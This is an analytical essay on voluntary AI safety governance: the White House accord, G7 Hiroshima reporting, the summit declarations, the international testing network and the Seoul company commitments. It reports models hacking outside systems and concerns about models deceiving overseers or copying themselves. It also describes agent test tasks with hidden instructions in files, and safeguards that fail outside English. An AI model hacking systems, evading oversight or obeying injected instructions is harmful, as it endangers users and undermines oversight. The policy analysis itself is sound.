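Trump argued that companies should be allowed to police themselves because the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to "get into". The argument has some merit, since the developers have the staff, the computing power and the records, and a regulator starting from nothing would need years to catch up. The accord was also quick to produce at a time when Congress could not agree on a law. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that technological change had made the proposals of an earlier congressional task force obsolete.

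The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but two of the signatories were more cautious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the pact was only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same words (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

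Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the whole approach. In remarks that Duball quotes, he argues that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. In his view, the race drives companies to make unsafe decisions, and the public bears the consequences. If he is right, a company that spends an extra month on safety bears the burden of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to others. A moral obligation would have to outweigh that disadvantage every time a rival is about to release something.

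The design of the accord is more promising than its lack of penalties suggests. It resembles the way a listed company controls its accounts. Staff follow set procedures, an internal team checks their work, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee hears from both. A committee that hears directly from the auditor can learn things that executives would rather not share. But financial auditors work from detailed accounting standards, regulators inspect the audit firms, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. Under the accord, the companies that face the audits will meet to set the standards, and the announcement named no regulator to inspect the auditors.

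On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By that account, people at OpenAI saw the danger but lacked the power to act on it. Another internal team might have been ignored too, but a board committee could have intervened if the warnings had reached it and its members had been willing to overrule management. A board is less likely to intervene at a company dominated by one person, such as Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

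### The accord against the three recommendations

The accord is more precise than the 2023 pledges. Anyone with access to a company can check whether it has an external auditor or an independent board committee, but there is no exact point at which a company has "advanced privacy". It is less clear what the auditor must establish. Judging whether controls "work" requires a standard, such as a limit on how often a model may reach outside its test environment before the company has to stop training it. The published accounts by Mascellino, Basu and Duball mention no such limit and no deadline. The wording "auditor or evaluator" could also let a company choose the lighter check, a test of the model alone.

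The accord is also better targeted, since it is for companies that train and deploy frontier models rather than the whole industry. Nvidia is an awkward fit because it earns most of its money from chips. Its most important decisions for AI safety may be about who gets those chips, which the four layers do not cover.

Public verification is the weakest part. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the reported terms don't require anyone to publish the findings or the auditor's name. Researchers who rely on public documents might therefore be unable to tell whether a company carried out all four layers or none.

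In early December 2026, four of the accord's signatories (Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI) and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. These ten principles for "responsible development" followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. They are separate from the accord, so signing them does not show that a company has set up the accord's four layers. If the accord's six signatories reported every six months, as Wang and colleagues recommend, their first reports on the accord would be due at the end of March 2027.

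## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and its company reports

Since 2025, companies have filed public reports on their commitment to a code of conduct that the G7 wrote for them. The reports are much like those that Wang and colleagues recommend for a different commitment.

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), named after the Japanese city where they met in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* followed later that year. It builds on the OECD AI principles but addresses only organisations that develop the most advanced systems. The code is voluntary, but the G7 governments committed to propose ways of monitoring whether organisations act on it. The White House pledge of the same year included no such commitment.

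### The 11 actions

| Purpose | What developers should do |
| --- | --- |
| Find and reduce risks | 1. Test systems and reduce their risks, before and after release<br>2. Watch released systems for weaknesses, incidents and misuse |
| Inform others | 3. Publish what systems can and cannot do<br>4. Share information about risks and incidents<br>5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk |
| Keep systems secure | 6. Protect models and data against thieves, hackers and disloyal staff |
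| Identify AI content | 7. Develop watermarks or similar tools |
| Serve the public | 8. Give priority to research on safety and risks to society<br>9. Build AI for problems in climate, health and education |
| Agree on methods, protect data | 10. Help develop international technical standards<br>11. Protect personal data and intellectual property |

Under the first action, developers should combine their own tests with independent external ones, in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, especially before release. They should keep track of their data and design decisions so that they can trace faults. The G7 lists the risks to look for, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves, bias, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. But developers promise only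 to "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate". The code also rules out systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but it doesn't define "substantial", so each company can set its own threshold.

The second and fourth actions cover incidents. Developers should monitor a system after release, deal with the problems they find and keep records of reported incidents. The G7 encourages them to consider paying outsiders who report flaws. Developers should also share information about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with other companies, governments and researchers. The code does not define an incident, set a reporting deadline or name an office to receive reports. If a chatbot told 40 people the wrong dose of a medicine before its developer corrected the fault, the developer could log the case, tell nobody outside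 the company, and argue that it had followed the code because it judged disclosure inappropriate.

The code is more concrete on security. Developers should store model weights in a secure environment with limited access, assess cybersecurity risks, review their defences regularly, and run a programme to detect insider threats.

### From the code to a questionnaire

G7 ministers meeting in Trento in March 2024 committed to developing a monitoring system, and the G7 asked the OECD to design it. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries tested a draft reporting scheme between 9 July and 6 September. They included developers, start-ups, research institutions, and AI compliance and auditing firms. The OECD then compared the draft with other reporting schemes to avoid asking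 companies for the same information twice, and launched the finished version on 7 February 2025.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* is a questionnaire with 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing risks and security, publishing information about AI systems, governance and incidents, marking AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. A company has to describe how it tests systems before they leave development, whether it uses independent experts, and how it shares information about incidents. Almost all the answers are free text of any length. No question asks for the number of incidents in the past year or for an example of a test that delayed a release. At the end, the company ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

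The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. When the framework launched, OECD staff were to confirm only that a company had answered every question and that its links worked, according to Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025). The OECD now states in the disclaimer on its register that it does not review, screen or verify reports before publication. Companies that report may appear under a HAIP brand, but the OECD warns that this does not endorse their practices or certify that they comply with the code. The code has no procedure for handling breaches.

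OECD analysts read the reports to write summaries that cover them as a group, but it is less clear who else reads them. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) surveyed 110 people in the AI field, and about half were familiar with the scheme but lacked detailed knowledge of it. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness among ordinary buyers of AI is probably lower.

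### What the first reports contained

Nineteen organisations reported between February and April 2025, and the OECD analysed 20 reports in September 2025. The reports came from large developers such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, from Japanese technology and telecommunications companies, and from smaller organisations, including a Korean preparatory school.

On risk assessment, the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that larger technology firms tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Smaller organisations focused more on the risks of their own sector, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier summary of the first 19 reports. Some organisations used outside audits or expert panels to check their risk management,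 and several published updates about incidents or exchanged information about threats.

These summaries often use words like "some" and "several", partly because free-text answers are hard to count. In its press release, the OECD (2025) stated more strongly that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports show only that developers said they were taking such steps.

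Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports, including four that arrived after the OECD's analysis. Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, and one co-author has since joined Amazon's cloud business. Their findings are still fairly critical. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on a model. A buyer comparing two suppliers might find that one had described its policies and the other a product. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. Most did not clearly distinguish current practices from planned ones, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates.

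### What an answer is worth

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question about testing before release partly with facts that outsiders could check. Before launching its GPT-4o model in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. OpenAI also named the British and American AI institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo, as outside testers, and any of the four could have objected if this was false. But OpenAI's answer did not state what the red-teamers found or whether their work had changed the launch. For some results, OpenAI referred readers to the documents it publishes with its models.

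Other organisations approached the questionnaire so differently that their answers are hard to compare with OpenAI's. TELUS Digital, a Canadian service company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Data Privacy and AI, a tiny German consultancy, described how it advises its clients. The length of a report is also not a reliable measure of its substance. In Bogen and colleagues' list of submissions, TELUS Digital's report is the second longest at 43 pages, after Microsoft's at 60, while OpenAI's is 30 pages and Anthropic's is 10.

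OpenAI was vaguer about incidents. It said it shares information about them "when appropriate", through messages to customers, legally required disclosures and public posts about incidents with a broader impact. Its answer gives no example or time limit, so readers cannot tell which incidents OpenAI would not disclose.

OpenAI's security answer is more useful. Wang and colleagues had looked for insider-threat programmes in documents published by the end of 2024 and found evidence of one only at Anthropic. Less than four months later, OpenAI told the OECD that it had a dedicated insider-threat team. OpenAI might have published this anyway, but it seems to have disclosed it because it was asked directly. It added that an independent party audits its security at least once a year, but did not name the auditor or give the findings.

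OpenAI also reported in 2025 that it monitored advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, in real time to "track and enforce safe behavior". But in 2026 its models hacked into outside systems. OpenAI's answer may have been accurate when it was written, since models and controls change quickly, but it gave readers no way to judge how well the monitoring worked.

### Version 2.0

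The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The seven themes stayed the same, but the OECD (2026) now distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that only use AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Several questions combine tick boxes with space for a description. The OECD also added questions about AI agents.

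Small and medium-sized firms were the main target. Of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues studied, 18 had at least 250 employees. Small firms often lack the staff to write such a report, and those that build on another company's model may not know what data went into it. The OECD also had a commercial motive. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said in the OECD press release that reporting would help firms of all sizes adopt AI.

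Early results suggest that many companies still describe specific practices after the simplification, which could have reduced detail because ticking a box is easier than explaining a practice. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, gives counts where the first analysis used vague quantities. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's life.

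Only eight of the 26 described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. As with the White House scores, some of the other 18 may do this without having written about it. Assessing the whole system matters because a model that is harmless in conversation may do damage once it can send email or make payments. One firm with fewer than ten employees examines each tool for what it "could do without human action". Descriptions like this are more informative than a ticked box, and the OECD would lose a lot of useful information if it later dropped them to make reporting even easier.

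### Who reports and who does not

By the end of November 2026, the OECD's register held 60 reports from 44 organisations. Of these reports, 25 were from 2025 and 35 were under version 2.0. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round had reported again, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD invites annual updates but cannot require them. Amazon's only report dates from October 2025.

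Meta, Nvidia and xAI have never filed a report, although all three signed the White House accord in September 2026. Apple has never filed a report either. More than 50 organisations had pledged by the end of May to complete the new questionnaire, but six months later more than half of them, including the French developer Mistral AI, had not done so. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September, but its next full analysis will now include those that arrive by 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

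Chinese developers, by contrast, are absent because they are ineligible. Bogen and colleagues explain that an organisation must come from a member of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, an associated group of governments, or from a country that adheres to the OECD principles. The rule also excludes companies from some countries that support the Hiroshima process, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

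Encouragement from governments appears to affect who takes part. Japan, which started the process, supplied nine of the 25 reports in 2025, and France supplied none. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and promoted the new version, ten of the 35 reports came from French organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP. Wider participation is good, but the rising total may obscure how few of the companies that build the most powerful models take part, even though the G7 wrote the code for them.

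### Reporting without verification

Reporting can improve how a company is organised. Several participants told the OECD that writing a report had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. A security team that has to describe its incident procedure may realise that it needs to create one. Companies can also see how others handle the same problem, and answering the same questions encourages them to use common terms.

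Reporting takes fairly little work for large firms, particularly in Europe. CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80 percent of the questions concern matters covered by the EU rules, and that 58 percent of those align strongly or partially with the rules. A company could therefore reuse at least some of its existing evidence for about 46 percent of the whole questionnaire. Companies that already comply with EU law may also not have to change much to report.

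The case against the reporting scheme is that it gives companies little incentive to improve their controls. A company with excellent controls can file a report that looks much like one from a company with weaker controls and a talented writer, so it gains little from its extra effort. Bogen and colleagues found that some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny, which could have provided the most detail, instead relied on documents they had already chosen to publish. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the scheme's design had filed a report.

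Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Their objection is reasonable as long as nobody verifies the answers, because a company that admitted to three serious incidents would rank below one that had hidden ten. Independent checks would weaken the objection, since companies that hid incidents would risk exposure. But the checks would cost money and might drive away the small firms that version 2.0 was designed to attract.

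Bogen and colleagues propose an easier step, which is for companies to disclose which parts of a report were independently audited, who audited them, when, and what the auditors found. OpenAI could have added this information to its answer on security without a new audit. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that governments and large customers favor companies with meaningful reports when choosing suppliers. That would give companies such as Meta a reason to report, but buyers who did not insist on audited answers could reward companies for describing safeguards that do not work.

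## What states promised at the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The White House pledges and the Hiroshima code cover what companies should do. At four summits between November 2023 and February 2026, governments also made promises about their own conduct. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park, South Korea and Britain hosted the second in Seoul, and the next two took place in Paris and New Delhi. None of the resulting texts is legally binding or appoints anyone to check whether governments have kept their promises.

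The summit texts changed a great deal in just over two years. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts the references to AI safety in each summit's main declaration.

| Summit | Who signed or endorsed | References to safety | Notable absences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 14 (leaders' text) | China, Russia |
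| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye |

Counting words is a crude method, and one of the references in the Paris text is only the name of the first summit. The commitments governments made on safety are more informative.

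### Bletchley and Seoul

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on these risks, which left each government to decide whether action was appropriate. They also planned to build national policies, including tools for safety testing and public-sector expertise, but accepted that their approaches might differ. The signatories included China, the United States, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

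According to Singh and colleagues, countries and companies also agreed at Bletchley that governments would test the next generation of models before deployment. Several governments then set up institutes to do this testing.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the two texts that governments signed in Seoul. In the first, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", supported the creation of more safety institutes, and stated their ambition to link them in a network. They also took note of a safety pledge that 16 AI companies had made at the summit. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China joined the discussions but signed neither text.

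### The shared thresholds

The ministers' statement contained the most specific safety promise of the four summits. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify shared thresholds at which a frontier model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They were concerned that a model might give terrorists or other non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They wanted proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit, about nine months later.

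To set a usable threshold, someone had to choose a test and a number. Governments might have agreed, for example, that a model needs extra safeguards if novices using it complete twice as many steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure as novices using only a search engine. Developers in every country could then have run the same trial, and regulators would not have had to rely on each company's own idea of "severe".

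Neither later summit produced shared thresholds. Of the 27 countries, 21 signed the Paris statement and 25 endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but neither document mentions thresholds. Companies have set their own, so each developer decides how much risk is too much for its models.

The ministers may not have broken their word, strictly speaking. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration", and a government could satisfy that by attending a few meetings. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, was much firmer. It said countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", so anyone who read only the press release would have expected thresholds to follow.

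The statement also did not say who would write the proposals for thresholds. The 28 signatories were jointly responsible for them, so no particular signatory had to deliver them. Ministers had looked forward to an international scientific report on AI safety by the same deadline. That report had a chair and a team of writers, and it came out in January 2025. The network of institutes, whose members had their own staff, started work within six months of the Seoul summit.

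### Paris and the two refusals

The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories, is mostly about subjects other than safety, such as access to AI in poorer countries, the energy AI consumes, and its effects on jobs. Its main sentence on safety is that harnessing the benefits of AI "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. They promised nothing about weapons, loss of control or the testing of models.

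The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Singh and colleagues report that Britain found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. They infer from the vice president's speech at the summit that the United States wanted governments to talk more about AI's opportunities and believed excessive European regulation could hold back innovation. Stronger language on risk might have won over Britain but made an American signature even less likely.

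Days after the summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with national security as its priority.

### New Delhi

The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. News reports often give lower totals because endorsements kept arriving after the summit. The count was 88 on 21 February, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought it to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are on the list.

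The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety". In the passage on "secure and trusted AI", the endorsers "recognize the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation". This is weaker than Bletchley's promise to cooperate, and a government could endorse the passage without changing anything it does.

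One of the summit's working groups had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of resources for testing AI, particularly in poorer countries. The declaration instead includes a "Trusted AI Commons", a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. Countries that cannot afford to develop their own tests may find it useful, but nobody has to contribute to it or use it.

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Singh and colleagues put the investment announcements at more than $200 billion and report that the American delegation strongly opposed any mechanism for governing AI globally, even though the United States endorsed the declaration.

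### The promises of 13 developers

India also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which 13 developers signed. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists 11 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

In the first commitment, the companies promise to publish anonymised, aggregated statistics on how people use their AI systems. The deadline is the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. The companies can publish the statistics directly or through international collaborations (Kumar, 2026, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*). India wants the figures to help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. They could also help with safety. For example, if a tenth of conversations in Bengali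 were about medicines, health officials would know what to test first, though the companies have not promised that kind of detail.

The second commitment is to improve how companies evaluate AI in different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests neglect. This matters for safety because a model's safeguards can hold in one language and fail in another. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights, on 75 harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave unsafe answers to 35 of the 375 requests (9.3 percent) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, so testing only in English would have missed the problem. One small model is weak evidence about the largest ones, and software did both the translation and the scoring, which may have introduced errors.

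In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the commitment as "a massive step forward" but worry that companies will treat it as a formality. They argue that translating an English test is not enough. Tuberculosis, for example, is far more common in India than in most Western countries, so a translated medical test may leave out questions that Indian patients would ask. They want independent evaluators, and they want companies to publish results periodically, even from tests they run themselves.

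Neither commitment covers biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and neither sets a minimum score. A company could find that its safeguards fail in Swahili and still release the model in Kenya without breaking either commitment. The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima questionnaire, which Meta has never completed.

### The network of government institutes

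The most concrete product of the summits is the network that leaders called for in Seoul. Government institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Their mission statement, ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes them as technical organisations. They develop tests and compare methods, and the network does not regulate companies.

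In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK institute became its coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety" (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025), but it fits the members' work, which had mostly been figuring out how to test models. All ten members, including the United States, were still in the network in 2026. China and India are not members.

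### How a joint test works

The network's third joint test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how nine of the members ran it. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the other part, on cybersecurity.

For Singapore's part of the testing, the institutes assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Nearly all came from public collections, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. Some of the public tasks had been written for chatbots and asked only for instructions, so the institutes reworded them to tell an agent to carry out the action. They also wrote simulated tools, so an agent could appear to send money or read a private file without affecting anyone. They then translated the material from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili,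 Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations.

Singapore ran the tasks on its testing platform, Moonshot, with two agents. One used a larger closed-weight model and the other a smaller open-weight model. The report doesn't name either model. Two more models judged every step the agents took, and human annotators then marked each attempt as a pass or a fail.

What counts as a pass depends on the task:

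- If a user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport, the agent must refuse.
- If a user asks for something harmless but a file contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, the agent must not carry out the hidden instruction. It fails if it refuses the harmless task altogether.
- If a harmless request is risky or unclear, the agent must avoid the harm or ask for clarification. One task has the agent post a list of tweets, one of which contains a password.

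The pass rate is the number of passes divided by the number of tasks. In the unclear cases, an agent also fails if it cannot use the tools, so a low pass rate could mean that the agent is dangerous or merely incompetent. The difference matters in this test because the smaller model officially supported only three of the nine languages.

The institutes also calculated a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a judging model and the human annotators disagreed. If they disagreed on 30 of 150 tasks, the rate would be 20 percent, which is too high for the model to grade alone. But the annotators could see the models' verdicts while they worked, which may have swayed some of them and made the models look more reliable than they are.

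### What the joint tests produced

An earlier joint test, published in February 2025, examined whether safeguards hold in different languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the test's leaders. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. A model scored the answers and human annotators checked them.

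In both tests the institutes cared more about methods than scores. The full report on the language test, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), presents the scores as "useful indications" for future work, and its main product is a common approach that institutes in different countries can use. The institutes applied lessons from the language test to the agent test by using two judging models instead of one, translating the judges' instructions as well as the tasks, and recording whether answers were comprehensible and free of invented details. From the agent test they learned that software tools are harder to translate than tasks, because programmers in different countries follow different habits. They also had few public agent tests to choose from.

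These gains help people who test AI, but they are less useful to a hospital in Nairobi that wants to know whether a particular product is safe in Kiswahili, especially because the report does not name the models. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not participate in either test.

In 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice, meant for outside evaluators. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to define what a test is for, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and keep proper records. The White House accord came without a testing standard, so the auditors that companies promised to hire under it could use this guidance. The guidance covers how to measure a capability, but someone would still have to decide what level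 of it is unacceptable.

### Access to models

The network gives its members no right to examine a company's models. In the Seoul statement that led to its creation, leaders mentioned sharing information about models "as appropriate", but not access to them. Open-weight models are convenient for joint tests because anyone can download them. For closed models, an institute generally needs the developer's consent, as the US institute did when it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer can give one institute early access and refuse another, even if both are members.

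Members also have unequal access within the joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African evaluation projects, classifies the language test as an "extractive collaboration". Kenya annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers, but it worked from results on Singapore's platform. The study found no record that Kenya had direct access to the models, chose them, or had a right to repeat the test. The criticism is a little harsh, since both models were open and Kenya could have downloaded them if it had the computing power. Kenya also had more influence over the agent test, for which it wrote some of the tasks.

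### From safety to opportunity

According to TIME, the summits were "initially designed" for governments to coordinate global action against threats from advanced AI. They lost that purpose as governments let the promise of shared thresholds lapse, stopped mentioning catastrophic harm, and in New Delhi endorsed a declaration that did not contain the word "safety", even though models were far more capable than in 2023.

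Another explanation is that wider membership required this. Most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration have no frontier developer to supervise. Whether AI works in their languages, schools and clinics may matter more to them than a threshold for models built in California, and Singh and colleagues defend these as legitimate aims for global cooperation, not secondary ones. Iran and Israel both endorsed the text, as did Russia and Ukraine, and a text acceptable to all four was unlikely to be demanding.

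The lists of signatories only partly support this explanation. China, India and Brazil had accepted Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm, and Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the countries that promised to work on thresholds. The Paris statement attracted twice as many countries as Bletchley and still called for AI to be safe. By New Delhi the summits had gained 32 more countries and also regained the United States, which had wanted less talk of risk. The word may therefore have been left out more to win American support than to accommodate a larger membership. India's preferences mattered too, since it had planned from the start to concentrate on practical uses of AI.

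At the Seoul summit, a small group of leaders signed one text and a larger group of ministers signed another. The countries that wanted thresholds could have done the same in Paris and New Delhi, agreeing on thresholds among themselves while everyone else discussed languages and jobs. They did not, and no group of governments put safety back in the title of a declaration until November 2026.

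## The Seoul commitments of frontier AI companies

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Companies that signed promised to set their own thresholds for severe risk. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined later. The UK government last added names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025.

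The signatories include Chinese, Emirati, French and South Korean companies, none of which signed the White House pledge of 2023. The Seoul text also commits companies to stop if they cannot make a model safe enough, a promise the White House pledge lacked.

### The eight paragraphs

By the Paris summit of February 2025, each company was to publish a safety framework, its policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks. The full text, reproduced in the online AI policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out the other commitments in eight numbered paragraphs. Nearly all of these paragraphs leave a decision to the company.

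| Paragraph | What the company promises | Qualifier | What the qualifier allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Before and during training "as appropriate"; outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Training a model without assessing it first; ignoring outside results |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and check whether a model has breached them | "Unless adequately mitigated"; advice from the home government "as appropriate" | Deciding alone what is intolerable and which safeguards are adequate |
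| III | Explain how it will choose safeguards and apply them | Security controls for "unreleased" model weights | Publishing the weights, after which these controls no longer matter |
| IV | Set out what it will do at a threshold, and not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep risk below the threshold | "If they assess"; "in the extreme" | Judging its own remaining risk |
| V | Keep improving its methods and safeguards | "As needed" | Spending as little as it thinks necessary |
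| VI | Keep to paragraphs I to V and assign people and money to them | "Sufficient" resources | Deciding what is sufficient |
| VII | Tell the public how it is doing all this | Except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit; private details to governments "as appropriate" | Withholding test results; publishing late, since there is no deadline |
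| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its compliance | "If at all" | Answering that no outsiders take part |

The most important commitments are in paragraphs II and IV, where companies promise to set limits on risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep it within them. Suppose a company decides not to tolerate a model that lets more than 5 percent of untrained people complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. In tests of a new model, 20 percent succeed, and after the company adds filters, 8 percent still do. If it can find no better safeguard, it has promised not to continue developing the model or deploy it.

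A company that wanted to avoid this could choose a threshold of 30 percent, or rely on a weak test of its filters. It could also choose a threshold so vague that nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, but the commitments offer some protection against that. Under them, companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, and "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

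Companies may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they tell the public and explain why. The text appoints nobody to check compliance and sets no penalties.

### Who published a framework

| Result | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Framework published by the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Framework published by March 2025 | Nvidia |
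| Draft at the deadline, full framework in August 2025 | xAI |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Several companies published only in the last days before the summit. The testing laboratory METR keeps a public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which showed 12 frameworks from the 20 signatories in December 2025. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the total was still 12 in September 2026. Eight companies have therefore missed the deadline by more than a year and a half without any formal consequence.

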